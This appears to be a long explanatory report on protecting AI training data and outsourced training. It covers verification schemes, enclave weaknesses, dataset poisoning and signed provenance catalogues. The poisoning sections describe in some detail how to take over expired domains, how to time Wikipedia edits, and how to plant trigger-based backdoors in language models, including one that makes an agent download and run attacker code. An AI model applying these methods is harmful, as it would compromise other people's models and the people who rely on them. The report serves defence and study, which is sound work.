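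*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Before training, the provider publishes hashes of the dataset, the base model and the settings. It then proves that each training step used only examples from that dataset and updated the parameters correctly, and combines these proofs into one. The customer should compare the published dataset hash with its own, because a provider can also produce a valid proof for a poisoned dataset.

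Akgül and colleagues report that each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and the final proof, which is 4 to 6 megabytes, takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. One pass through their 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would need 3,125 steps. Proving them one after another would take the provider roughly 15 to 27 hours.

These figures are hard to reconcile with other work. Jin and colleagues cite a leading system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a single token, and a training step processes thousands of tokens. Akgül and colleagues' abstract gives the size of the added parameters but not of the base model, which makes comparison difficult. Their paper also digresses at length into Wi-Fi sensing. Planning around its speeds would be unwise until someone else has reproduced them.

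### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system meant to let researchers show what data they trained on without anyone having to repeat the whole run. It produces a chain of signed records, one for each update to the model. Each record contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The system repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks that the results match.

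Hashing billions of parameters after every step would be slow, so the fingerprint uses fixed random weights to combine them into a much smaller set of numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves these numbers the same must affect many parameters at once. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but failed to change its behaviour meaningfully without being detected.

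The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective, but the tampering in these tests was spread evenly over the run. When the system checks 1% of updates, a trainer that tampers with just five updates has about a 5% chance of being caught. The chance reaches 95% if the trainer tampers with about 300.

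The practical version also depends on a checking program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. The paper cites the best-known design of this kind, which cryptographers broke soon after it was published. A stricter version replaces the assumption with cryptographic proofs, but the reported speeds are for the scrambled program. The system may be good enough for a research leaderboard, where cheats have little to gain, but a hospital should not rely on it against a provider with a strong motive to cheat.

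| Method | What a successful check shows | Models tested | Reported or calculated cost | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated training | The provider's model resembles those of honest competitors | Image classifiers and BERT | Share of steps checked × number of extra providers | Enough providers that are honest and don't collude |
| Proof-of-learning | The logged steps lead from one saved copy to the next | Small image classifiers | Storage for the saved copies, and the repeated steps | That the provider did not forge the log |
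| AFTUNE | The checked blocks follow from the agreed data, settings and base model | Up to 14 billion parameters | 11–36% more training time on language models | The enclave |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning | Every step followed the declared procedure on the declared data | LoRA fine-tuning | 17–31 seconds of proving per step | The cryptography and the proving software |
| Training Witnesses | The checked updates follow from the declared data and code | Up to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The scrambled checking program |

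None of these methods hides the training data from a provider that does the training. For that, the customer needs an enclave.

### How enclaves work, and what Chiron added

An enclave is an area of memory whose contents the processor hides from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the code loaded into the enclave. The customer checks the signature and the hash, and sends its data only if both are correct.

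This works when the customer knows what the code does. Managed training services often keep their methods secret, and secret code inside an enclave could smuggle the data out. Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Chiron*, addressed this by putting the provider's code in a sandbox, a program that restricts what other code can do, and putting the sandbox in an enclave:

1. The customer uses the attestation to confirm that the enclave contains the published sandbox and standard, public training software. It then sends its data in encrypted form.
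2. The provider's secret code can study the data and choose a suitable model, but the sandbox has cut off its access to the network and to storage.
3. The code passes a description of the model to the public training software, which builds and trains it.
4. If several enclaves share the work, they exchange parameters at fixed times in messages of fixed size, so the secret code can't send signals by varying either.
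5. Chiron encrypts the finished model with the customer's key and lets nobody else query it.

The last step prevents the provider from reading the parameters or querying the model, which blocks the data-hiding attacks that Song and Shmatikov, two of Chiron's designers, had published the year before.

Chiron protects the data but not the quality of the model. Hunt and colleagues accept that a provider could skip the training or return an inaccurate model, and they expect the customer to test it on held-out data. The provider's code also prepares each batch of examples, so it could presumably add triggers and wrong labels, and the backdoored model would pass that test. The customer also has to trust the sandbox, the training software and Intel, whose processors Chiron used. The provider's secret code could still leak small amounts of data by varying how it used the processor's memory, and the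 operating system could learn something by watching which parts of memory the enclave used.

### Confidential GPUs and the attacks of 2025

Intel's enclaves had only 128 megabytes of protected memory when Chiron appeared, far too little for a modern language model. Since then, processor makers have extended the protection to whole virtual machines, and Nvidia added it to its data-centre GPUs with the H100. The protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and each can provide an attestation. Microsoft and Google rent out these machines as "confidential computing".

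A hospital can load its own training code onto one of these machines, check the attestations and then send its X-rays. This is still in-house training on rented hardware, but the operator can no longer simply read the memory. Large jobs remain difficult. Jin and colleagues used enclaves only for the audit because, they note, support varies between types of chip and the protection is hard to extend across many machines.

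In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on current enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required control of the server's software and physical access to attach a device to its memory. Attackers could read data the enclave was supposed to hide, and they could undermine attestation. In TEE.fail, which affected recent Intel and AMD servers, the researchers obtained the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs.

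Intel and AMD say that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable if the customer is worried about hackers, other tenants or a remote administrator, but much less reassuring if the customer distrusts the company that runs the data centre, which has all the access these attacks require. The attacks also weaken AFTUNE, because a provider that can forge attestations can forge the result of an audit.

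### What a customer can use now

Confidential GPU machines are the only one of these protections that a customer can simply rent. They suit an organisation that has confidential data and staff who can run the training, but no machines of its own. The enclave makes an attack by the operator harder but not impossible, so the customer should choose an operator with strict physical security and no obvious reason to attack.

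A customer could also use replicated training today, though it would have to build the system itself. The method suits small classifiers, which are cheap to train in-house, and a team that can divide up a training run and compare the results could probably train the model itself. Replicated training is therefore most useful to a team that already trains on rented machines and wants to avoid relying on a single operator.

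AFTUNE's code is public, but a customer can use it only if the provider agrees to record the run. A large customer might be able to require this in its contract. Zero-knowledge proofs and Training Witnesses are still at the research stage. There is no independent evidence that zero-knowledge proofs are fast enough for large models, and the checking program in Training Witnesses has not been shown to withstand a determined attacker.

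A customer that has to outsource training before these methods mature can still make a later investigation possible. It should hash its data before the upload, choose the starting parameters and the order of the data, and require the provider to save copies of the model during the run. If it later suspects sabotage, it can pay another company to repeat the part of the run it doubts.

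## Poisoned web datasets and what a hash can catch

A hospital that hashes its own X-rays before sending them to a training service knows where the images came from, but a company that trains on pictures or text from the web may know only what was on a page when somebody compiled the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money or skill could change such data before the customer receives it. Neither requires help from the data supplier, so even an honest supplier could deliver altered data.

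### Datasets made of links

Many of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web links. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion links, each with a caption, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Curators publish links because distributing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. The customer runs a program that downloads whatever is at each link.

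The content at a listed address may have changed since the curator saw it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference. The simplest version takes advantage of expired domain names. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. An attacker can search the public list for expired domains, buy one, and put new pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list. The attacker doesn't need to know when customers will download the dataset, since every later download will include the new pictures.

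In 2022 the team looked up every domain in ten datasets. The table shows how many of the images were on expired domains, and the minimum share an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hash for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
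| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a kind that attackers can fool |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
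| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already had them |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already had them |

These small shares are cheap to buy. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M for a year. Old datasets are the most exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

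To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for earlier poisoning attempts and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

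### What a thousand swapped images can do

The attacker can't edit captions but can choose which captioned images to replace. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M with a model that learns to match pictures to text. They wanted the model to call an unrelated picture an apple, so they found 1,000 images that had "apple" in their captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy, and replaced them all with that picture. The model then learned to connect the picture with the word.

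This worked for six of the ten pictures they tried. In a second test, they put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe, so that a filter for explicit images would block the pictures. That worked for nine out of ten. Each picture needed only 1,000 swaps, or about one image in every 400,000.

### How the hash check works

The defence against split-view poisoning is simple:

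1. When the curator collects an image, a program computes its hash with a standard method such as SHA-256.
2. The curator publishes the hash in the list, next to the link and the caption.
3. The customer's download program fetches whatever is now at the link and computes its hash in the same way.
4. If the two hashes match, the program keeps the image. If they differ, it discards the image.

Suppose a list includes images of a stop sign and an apple, and an attacker has since bought the domain that hosted the apple image. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

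| Caption | Hash in the list | Hash of the download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at a crossroads | 7c1e4a | 7c1e4a | Keep |
| Red apple on a table | 4f90d2 | b83d17 | Discard |

The attacker can put any picture at the apple's address, but cannot feasibly make a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash. The check works without anyone judging whether the new picture is harmful.

A hash check needs a trustworthy list of hashes, because an attacker who can edit the list can replace the hash along with the image. This is one reason for curators to sign their lists.

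### The images lost to harmless changes

When a website resizes a photograph or saves it in a new format, the hash also changes. Carlini and colleagues measured this with CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A customer who applied the check would have had to discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless, and train on a third of the original dataset.

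A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would let the customer keep many of these images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But relying on them would remove the protection, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

The loss grows as a list ages, so the best time to download a dataset is soon after its release. The customer should keep the verified files, if the law allows, instead of downloading them again for each new model. NSA also asks curators to revisit their links regularly and remove or flag anything that has changed.

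### Hashes that nobody checks

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they recorded. The check is optional, so customers should make sure it is switched on.

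PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes for years with little effect. Among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, the team found only one that could verify the hashes.

Hashes that a curator adds late may also record files that have already changed. Nobody had saved the original files of LAION-400M, and about 175 million of its images had changed within months of its release. Its hashes presumably describe a later download, so they protect customers only from changes made after it.

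The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked them. Three more large datasets came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, also without hashes. The reviewers were right that the attack breaks no established defence, but customers are still exposed if their data supplier doesn't use one.

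### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself, and developers train on these snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably not get into a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach an article can make the edit just before then. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Volunteers may soon correct the live article, but the snapshot keeps the bad version.

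The timing is easy to predict. English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, published its progress, and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed:

expected copying time = start of this snapshot + time the article took to reach in the last one

If the previous snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, the attacker can expect the next one to do the same. These predictions were usually right to within about half an hour. Since roughly a third of corrections took longer than an hour, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and editing limits would keep an attacker below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

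A hash doesn't help here, because the publisher would compute it after the attacker's edit, and every customer would receive the poisoned article with a matching hash. A match proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so it can't show whether the data was harmless at that point. Lists of links have the same problem, because no curator can look at billions of images before hashing them.

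Defending against frontrunning requires changing how snapshots are made or released. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about nine in ten articles from a single malicious edit, if volunteers take two and a half hours on average to find it. Alternatively, the publisher could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, a one-day wait would let volunteers catch 90% of bad edits, compared with about 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither method stops an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

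General crawls of the web, such as the public archive Common Crawl, are even harder to protect because they have no trusted editors and no approved original version. The NSA suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it for now.

### How much poison a language model needs

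*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which was reassuring for large models because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

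The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and ended in several hundred random tokens. They intended this to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

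One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The measure of success was how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on this scale is already plain to a reader, and 250 documents produced an increase of over 200. The attack worked even on the largest model, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

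Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. One dishonest contractor at a labelling firm might therefore be able to supply enough poisoned examples to compromise the model of a customer that fine-tunes on bought data.

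It also casts doubt on an NSA recommendation, issued five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Mixing in more clean data made little difference in these experiments. Continuing to train on clean data after the last poisoned example did slowly weaken another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, but the team studied too few cases to say how long such training would have to last.

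Souly and colleagues acknowledge that gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. They did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the pattern holds for larger models. It also points out that attackers are limited less by how many documents they can write than by the difficulty of getting them into a dataset.

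### Looking for 250 documents by hand

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training text

If the clean documents average 1,000 tokens each, the largest model's training text contains about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million is poisoned. An engineer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. To have a 50% chance, the engineer would need to read about 720,000, which would take six working years at a minute each. If the dataset were 50 times larger but had the same 250 poisoned documents, the chance of finding one by reading 10,000 would be about 1 in 5,000.

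A program can scan the whole dataset and might well detect long runs of random tokens, but an attacker with a different aim can use poison that looks far more natural.

### More harmful behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied more harmful behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

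The poisoned documents worked best when they didn't look like examples of an attack. Many read like routine technical notes, such as a record of a software fix, and mentioned in passing that a certain kind of file path calls for the attacker's command. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. All later training used clean data.

| Poison in the training text | Trigger | Triggered requests on which the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries |
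|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 500,000 documents) | Ordinary file path | 92.7% |
| 0.1% (about 500,000 documents) | Rare string of characters | 10.5% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | Rare string of characters | 1.4% |

The backdoor survived the later training, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. But these results don't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a dangerous backdoor, because the most successful attack used about 2,000 times as many. With 2,500 documents the agent seldom obeyed, though that result comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, so it is unknown how many that trigger needs.

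Larger models were more vulnerable in every version of the experiment. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. Their largest model was smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest, so neither study settles how vulnerable the most advanced models are.

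### Getting poison past the filters

Developers filter web text before training, which might remove poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looking at ordinary websites that let outsiders add content. They followed the added text through the extraction and quality filtering that determines what enters a training set. Hu and colleagues cite their work as showing that poison can get through a realistic version of this process.

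Some deliberately bad content has already entered training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that feed junk to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. One of them, Nepenthes, generates a maze of worthless pages. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025, and one ended up in FineWeb, a public training dataset that Hu and colleagues also used. A single junk page is far less serious than a backdoor. Filtering was much less effective against defective code from another tool, Poison Fountain. About 94% of it passed a filter designed for code, although two-thirds of the samples that the researchers audited contained defects.

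A quality filter checks whether a document looks like good writing or good code, and a capable attacker can produce both. A customer therefore gains more from restricting where its data comes from, and from holding back and testing the data it buys. Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data at this scale, so they also recommend controls on what the finished agent may do. An agent that needs a person's approval before running a downloaded program can still have the backdoor, but the attacker must also get past that person.

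## Building a signed catalogue of training data

An organisation that chooses its sources carefully will still receive some bad data, and may discover this only after training several models on that data. It can use its training-data catalogue to find those models, but it may miss one if even a single step was not recorded.

### A worked entry

Suppose a hospital trains fracture classifiers on wrist X-rays from a partner clinic. Its catalogue entry for the X-rays might look like this. All the details are fictional, and real hashes are much longer.

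| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | WRIST, version 5 |
| Source | X-ray department, Eastholm Clinic |
| Permission | Agreement 112, which allows training of diagnostic models until December 2029 |
| Collection dates | 4–29 May 2026 |
| Supplier | Eastholm Clinic (delivery on 3 June 2026) |
| Hash on delivery | a41c |
| Current hash | c217 |
| Approver | Head of radiology, 26 June 2026 |
| Datasets built from it | EMERGENCY, version 1 (July 2026) |
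| Models trained on it | FRACTURE-2 (July 2026) |

Each hash covers the whole dataset. To compute it, the hospital hashes every file, lists the results and hashes the list. If the dataset changes, comparing the old and new lists shows which files differ.

The entry also needs the history of the dataset between delivery and training:

| Date | Transformation | Who did it | Images afterwards | Hash before | Hash after |
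|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Remove patients' names from the images | Hospital data team | 12,400 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 18 June | Add fracture labels | Outside labelling firm | 12,400 | 7be2 | d905 |
| 22 June | Delete duplicates | Hospital data team | 11,950 | d905 | 3f68 |
| 24 June | Resize | Hospital data team | 11,950 | 3f68 | c217 |

Each step's input hash must match the previous step's output hash. An auditor can follow this chain from c217 back to a41c, the hash of the files the clinic delivered.

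The chain doesn't prove that a step did only what its description says. The labelling firm could have altered some X-rays while adding the labels, and nobody could tell from the dataset's hash, because adding labels changes it anyway. The hospital can rule this out by asking for the labels in a separate file and checking that the returned images still have their original hashes.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also proposes recording the systems involved at each stage, and details such as a sensor's calibration or the version of a cleaning script. If the hospital keeps the script and the earlier files, it can repeat a step instead of trusting the description.

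### Tracing a poisoned source

In October the clinic discovers that an intruder altered some of the X-rays in its archive in May, before the delivery. The hospital searches its catalogue for everything that descends from a41c and finds two datasets and three models:

- WRIST, in all five versions
- EMERGENCY, which combines WRIST with the hospital's own X-rays
- FRACTURE-2, trained on WRIST
- TRIAGE-1, trained on EMERGENCY
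- FRACTURE-3, which staff made by fine-tuning FRACTURE-2 on the hospital's own X-rays

FRACTURE-3 was not trained on the clinic's images, but it may have inherited a backdoor from FRACTURE-2, as the Swedish sign classifier did from its American base model. The catalogue therefore has to link each model to its training data and to the model it started from.

The hospital then does the following:

1. *Quarantine.* It takes the three models out of service and blocks both datasets from new training runs. It keeps copies of everything, because investigators may need them.
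2. *Roll back.* It returns to FRACTURE-1, which it trained in February on its own X-rays. TRIAGE-1 had no predecessor, so staff go back to sorting emergency cases by hand.
3. *Retrain.* It rebuilds EMERGENCY without the clinic's images and trains new models from starting points that predate the delivery. It doesn't continue training FRACTURE-2, since the backdoor might survive.
4. *Update the catalogue.* It marks the delivery as poisoned so that nobody uses it again.

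To remove only the X-rays from the days of the intrusion, the hospital would need a collection date for every image and would have to trust the clinic's account of which days were affected. A few hundred missed files might be enough to create a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so it is safer to drop the whole delivery until the clinic can supply clean copies from a backup.

### When one step is missing

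Suppose the engineer who built EMERGENCY mistakenly recorded it as containing only the hospital's own X-rays. The search from a41c then finds only WRIST, FRACTURE-2 and FRACTURE-3, and the hospital quarantines them. TRIAGE-1, which was trained on the clinic's poisoned images, stays in service.

Nothing in the catalogue looks wrong, because the hash in EMERGENCY's entry matches the combined files and any signature on the entry is valid. The hospital may be worse off than with no catalogue, because it believes it has dealt with the problem.

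A search by individual file could still find the merge, since the clinic's images have the same hashes in EMERGENCY as in WRIST. But this search would fail too if the engineer had converted the images to another format.

A gap in the middle of a chain is easier to see. If nobody had recorded the removal of duplicates, the labelling step would end with d905 and the resizing would begin with 3f68. The hospital would know that the data had changed in between, but not whether a colleague had deleted duplicates or an intruder had added images. If it had kept the d905 version, it could compare the two file lists and see that 450 images had been removed and none added. Otherwise it would have to repeat the work from the last version it still had.

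### A record that nobody can quietly rewrite

The US National Security Agency published its May 2025 sheet on AI data security with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For provenance, NSA recommends that an organisation:

- inspect a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it on arrival
- have the person who makes a later change sign the new version
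- store each lasting change, such as a cropped or resized image, as a new entry that describes the change
- keep the history in a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but in which they can't alter old ones
- check the database's certificate at the start of every training run, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database

The ledger is meant to prevent any single party from manipulating the data without others noticing. NSA leaves the design open. Commonly, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone edits the record for 18 June, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the record for 22 June. A person who controls the whole ledger and all the signing keys could still rewrite every entry from 18 June onwards, so the hospital should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor.

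The check before training would detect an intruder's edits to the stored files but would miss the false entry for EMERGENCY, because the engineer had the authority to sign it. Investigators could at least use the signature to identify whom to ask.

An append-only record can also conflict with the need to delete data. NSA accepts that an organisation may have to remove old material, and a hospital may have to erase a patient's scans on request. The hospital can keep only hashes and descriptions in the ledger and store the images elsewhere. It can then delete a scan and record the deletion as another transformation, although it can no longer exactly restore earlier versions of the dataset.

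The NSA also recommends signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, which is sensible for records a hospital may need in twenty years. It suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material. Such a certificate doesn't cover compromises the supplier hasn't discovered, so Eastholm Clinic could have truthfully signed one in June.

### Tying the data to a model file

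The entry for WRIST names FRACTURE-2, but someone could replace the file and keep the name. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose attaching to each model a signed record containing six claims about its training.

| Claim | What it records | How a hospital could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions and hashes of datasets, and the rules for sampling from them | Find the models that used a bad file |
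| Code | Training scripts, configuration and their exact versions | Find the models that a faulty script affected |
| Environment | Software packages, library versions and the hash of the system image | Find the models trained with a compromised library |
| Settings | Training method, learning rate, batch size and random seeds | Repeat the run |
| Computing context | Type of chip and versions of its drivers | Account for small differences in a repeated run |
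| Run metadata | Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output files | Match a model file to its run |

The record contains only hashes for the random seeds and the computing context. A provider can keep such details private, and a customer can later check any value that the provider discloses. (A plain hash of a short seed gives little privacy, because anyone can hash all the likely numbers and look for a match.)

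None of the six claims explicitly covers the model that training started from, although a configuration file might name it. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model shouldn't rely on that file and should add the base model's hash to the record. The claims also don't cover permission to use the data, so the record can't replace the catalogue.

The signing works as follows:

1. When training ends, the system computes the hash of the model file.
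2. It writes the claims into a statement that gives this hash as its subject. The statement uses the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps by which people produce software.
3. It signs the statement through Sigstore. As Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, explain, this system issues short-lived keys tied to identities that people already have, and records the signatures in a log.
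4. Anyone who receives the model hashes the file, compares the result with the hash in the statement and verifies the signature.

Nobody can attach the statement to an altered or different model, because the hashes wouldn't match.

Tan and colleagues would make these checks compulsory at a "promotion gate", which every model or dataset has to pass before an organisation trains on it or puts it into use. The gate checks signatures and file formats, scans for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. In their one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, and a person decides what to do next.

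In this four-page position paper, Tan and colleagues report no working gate and no measurements. They plan to test the design on a malicious software package, a collection of harmful files from Hugging Face and some backdoored models. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files will matter just as much. They concede that scanning can't fully detect subtle backdoors, and that the value of signed records depends on how many publishers adopt them.

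### A prototype with measurements

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system built around similar ideas. A user uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform itself runs the training, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the record with its own key.

In tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card, producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so a hospital with terabytes of scans would wait longer, but the wait would probably still be short compared with training.

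Keeping the record reliable gives users less flexibility. They can't run their own code, because it could falsify the record or change the files, and the prototype supports only a few kinds of task. Bloomberg could not have trained its language model under these restrictions.

The hashes reveal later changes to a dataset, a model or a log. However, Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would go unnoticed, and the platform would sign an accurate record of training on it. The customer also has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back it, which would help if the alternative were a training company vouching for its own work.

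### What a signature alone establishes

A catalogue entry may support three claims that people easily confuse: that the data is unchanged, that its origin is known, and that a model was trained on this data and nothing else. A signature alone can show only that the data has not changed since it was signed, and only if someone checks the hash.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, point out that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact.

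A signature on a claim about where data came from identifies who vouches for it. If Eastholm Clinic signs a statement that its department took the X-rays, the hospital still has to decide whether the clinic is honest and in a position to know.

The claim that a model was trained on the listed images "and nothing else" is harder to support, because a signed list can leave out images that a dishonest training service added. The hospital therefore has to control the training run or use one of the methods for checking outsourced training. Vandendriessche and colleagues' platform supports the claim by running the training itself and allowing no outside code, so the claim is as reliable as the platform.

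*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) offers a useful rule for engineering records in general, that evidence should count only towards facts its source can establish. The clinic can confirm where it took the X-rays, the labelling firm can confirm who labelled them, and the hospital's training system can record which files it loaded. If the labelling firm signs a statement that patients gave permission, the hospital should give it no weight, even if the signature is valid. Koch has not yet shown that his full scheme works better in practice than existing tools, but a hospital can apply this rule without adopting the rest of the scheme.

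### Choosing a format

A hospital could keep its catalogue in an ordinary database, but it needs common formats to exchange records with suppliers, auditors and other software. The main formats serve different purposes.

According to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), *datasheets* tell human readers about a dataset's purpose, contents and suitable uses, how it was collected and processed, and who distributes and maintains it. A radiologist could learn from one that all the patients in WRIST were adults and decide not to use the dataset for a children's classifier. But developers often combine hundreds of datasets, and their datasheets are hard to merge. Mahari and colleagues therefore generate "data provenance cards", structured files that software can search and developers can merge when they combine datasets.

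The provenance standards of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, give suppliers and buyers a common set of labels for facts about data. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbit of Cisco says that the Alliance identified eight essential categories of information, and she stresses knowing who is responsible for data, what has happened to it and how people are using it. If Eastholm Clinic and the hospital both use these labels, the hospital's software can read the clinic's record without anyone retyping it. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes labels that apply even to single tables and columns, which would let a hospital record that a patient's age came from one system and the diagnosis from another.

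These standards are still changing. In March 2025, the standards organisation OASIS announced that a new committee would develop the Alliance's version 1.0.0, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat (OASIS, 2025). The committee's draft, dated 7 May 2026, went out for public comment, according to OASIS's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC*. A separate international standard on data provenance reached its final draft in July 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181*, 2026). A hospital that starts now should expect to rename some fields later.

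*Bills of materials* list a product's parts in a form that software can read. When someone finds a flaw in a software package, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that contains the package. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now cover data and models too. An example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* links a text-to-speech model to its training dataset and to the earlier model it was built on. The hospital needed those links to find FRACTURE-3. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes 36 fields added to SPDX for datasets, models and their provenance.

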